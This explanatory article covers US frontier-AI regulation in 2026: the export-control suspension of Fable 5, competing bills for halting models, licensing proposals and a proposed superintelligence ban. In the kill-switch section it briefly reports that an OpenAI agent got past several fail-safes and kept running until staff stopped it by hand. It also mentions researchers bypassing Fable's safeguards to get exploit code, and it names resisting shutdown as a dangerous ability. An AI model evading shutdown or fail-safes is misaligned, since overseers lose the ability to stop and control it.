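The sponsors now disagree about how far the bill should override state law. The July version would stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, and is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. Lau and colleagues report that in November Trahan was reworking the bill to displace only weaker state laws. Her version would also add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

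### The 18 days without Fable 5

The US government has forced a frontier model off the market without any AI law. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and Mythos has fewer.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive did not explain the national security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it complied by switching both models off for everyone, including Americans.

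Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The directive treated access by a foreigner in California as an export of the model. The same idea of an export had made Peter Junger worry about teaching foreign students in the 1990s.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors would bypass the safeguards too.

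Anthropic disputed how much this mattered, saying in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the suspension withheld only what attackers could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, though government testers could check it by running the same prompts. In the government's defence, three days after a launch it is hard to tell a narrow trick from the first sign of a general one, and Anthropic itself doubts that any model can fully resist such tricks.

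The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies on 26 June, and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also caused more refusals of harmless programming requests. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to provide staff to help test them.

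Officials also used informal pressure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and Bove cites a Politico report that they had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

In a statement that appears in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It objected that this directive had no such process. It also argued that recalling a product over one narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

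### Who could stop a model?

The EU already has a general power of this kind, and American legislators have several versions of one to choose from.

| Measure | Status | Grounds for stopping a model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Breach of the provider's duties, or serious concern about systemic risk | The European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, introduced in July 2026 | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary, with a hearing and court review |
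| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no public text | The government judges the model unsafe | The government, though the company can go to federal court |
| Anthropic's bill | The company is lobbying for it | A risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion of damage | A federal judge, on the Commerce Department's evidence |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Rep. Ted Lieu plans to push it in the new Congress | Certain catastrophic incidents caused by AI | The Homeland Security Secretary |

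The Senate draft would also give developers a "duty of care", an obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account that the draft would override state AI laws and that the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, in their talks, had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Thune and Cruz lose control of the Senate and its commerce committee in January, so a deal on their terms has become less likely.

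Under Anthropic's bill, an independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess a company and its models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that an evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department, which would then have to persuade a judge in Washington, D.C. No other agency could order a company to stop a release. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as this did not affect the evaluator's independence, but that condition would be hard to guarantee.

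The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Commerce Secretary act first. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with fresh findings. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

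Letting the government act before a judge rules works better in a real emergency, because a developer that loses 45 days can still release its model afterwards, whereas nobody can recall published weights. Putting the judge first gives more protection against a government with a grudge, which Anthropic has reason to care about. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But a judge would need to decide a very technical question within days, probably with less help from independent experts than either side would like.

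Neither bill would probably have allowed an order over Fable 5's flaws on grounds of catastrophic risk, because a few bugs that weaker models could also find are far less serious than 50 deaths. If the FRONTIER Act passed, officials might still be able to use export controls by citing another national security reason, since the bill would be the exclusive route only for restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk.

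The bills also apply at different stages. According to press accounts, the Senate draft and Anthropic's bill concern release. The FRONTIER Act would also let officials suspend development and internal use, so it could have applied to OpenAI's agents while they were still in the laboratory. But someone would have had to tell the government in time, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

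Kill-switch rules apply at an even later stage. Lieu's bill would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI systems, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after a system caused a catastrophic incident, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Maintaining that ability is a sensible minimum that companies should want anyway. It may be harder than it sounds, since Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent got past several fail-safes and kept running until staff stopped it by hand. A developer also can't switch off a stolen copy or an open-weight model on somebody else's computer.

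### Licensing

The FRONTIER Act licenses verifiers, not models or training runs, and New York only requires developers to register. The EU requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross its compute threshold, but the developer may keep training in the meantime.

Of the laws in force, China's come closest to licensing. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. In practice this works much like approval before launch. The assessment is largely about what a chatbot may say, and the rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. They therefore do not limit what a Chinese laboratory can train, but a licence for hazardous AI would need to cover training.

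The United States briefly had a similar restriction on access to one finished model. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the June controls as a licence requirement, so for 18 days Anthropic needed the government's permission to let foreigners use Fable 5.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a licensing system for the most advanced AI systems. It would pause their development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval before deploying them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage, including training, and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as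 resisting shutdown.

### Prohibition

The same bill, which Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which Gizmodo explains as forced shutdown and legal dissolution. The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress.

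The main problem with Sanders and Casar's bill to ban AI superintelligence is its definition. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition covered any system that could match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that several products on sale already meet that test. The definition in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* is narrower, covering systems that exceed human performance in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity.

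According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's other criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. If meeting any one of these were enough, GPT-6 Astra would already be illegal under the bill. If a system had to meet all of them, developers might not know until after training whether they had committed a crime.

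A published compute limit would deter companies as well as a vaguely defined crime would, and companies would know in advance what was legal. Supporters of the vague version could reply that uncertainty is useful because developers who fear prison will stay well within the law. That caution is reasonable for a system that might end human life, but a vague crime is a poor way to encourage it because researchers could also face prison if their systems turned out to be more capable than they expected.

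The bill would make it American policy to restrain developers abroad by seeking international agreements against superintelligence and using export controls. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, plans a separate bill that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place.

### Where the politics stand

The Trump administration opposes broad controls. In September, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in". He sees AI as essential to international competition and the stock market, and he prefers companies to police themselves. The legislative framework that the White House sent Congress in March 2026 concentrates on other matters, such as child safety, electricity prices and intellectual property. But his administration barred foreigners from Fable 5, so it objects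 more to standing rules than to intervention.

Democrats take control of both houses in January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most want binding safety rules, but they disagree about how far to go. Some would start with audits and incident reports, while Sanders wants a national emergency declared. They have not agreed whether federal law should override state law or whether AI should have its own committee. In November, incoming committee chairs who did not want to lose their authority to a special panel lobbied Representative Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker.

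They will also need at least four Republican senators, because ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes. Overriding a veto would take eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives.

Some Republicans are working with Democrats on AI bills. Obernolte wrote the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, and Senator Josh Hawley has joined the Democrat Chris Murphy on a bill to let victims of AI hacking sue the developers and operators of agents. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills and advise Congress quickly after an incident.

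Companies also disagree. Anthropic wants binding rules for all frontier developers, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has called for independent checks and an "emergency brake". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has argued that the safest approach to superintelligence is to distribute it widely. Sceptics suspect that companies asking for rules want to protect their lead or prevent stricter laws. That may be true of some companies, but it does not explain why employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the Sanders bill, which would pause much of their own work.

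Advocacy groups' proposals vary just as widely. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers and thinks the next Congress could agree on something. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants incident reports, liability rules and government authority to halt models that pose catastrophic risks. A new group called Irreplaceable wants to stop all frontier development and has started a campaign costing at least $1 million, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, though people who think so may not support any particular bill.

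State legislatures may act before Congress. Democrats won full control of six more states in November and now hold 30 governorships. Each new state law would give AI companies another reason to ask Congress for a single federal standard, and would give Democrats in Congress more to lose by accepting a weak one.
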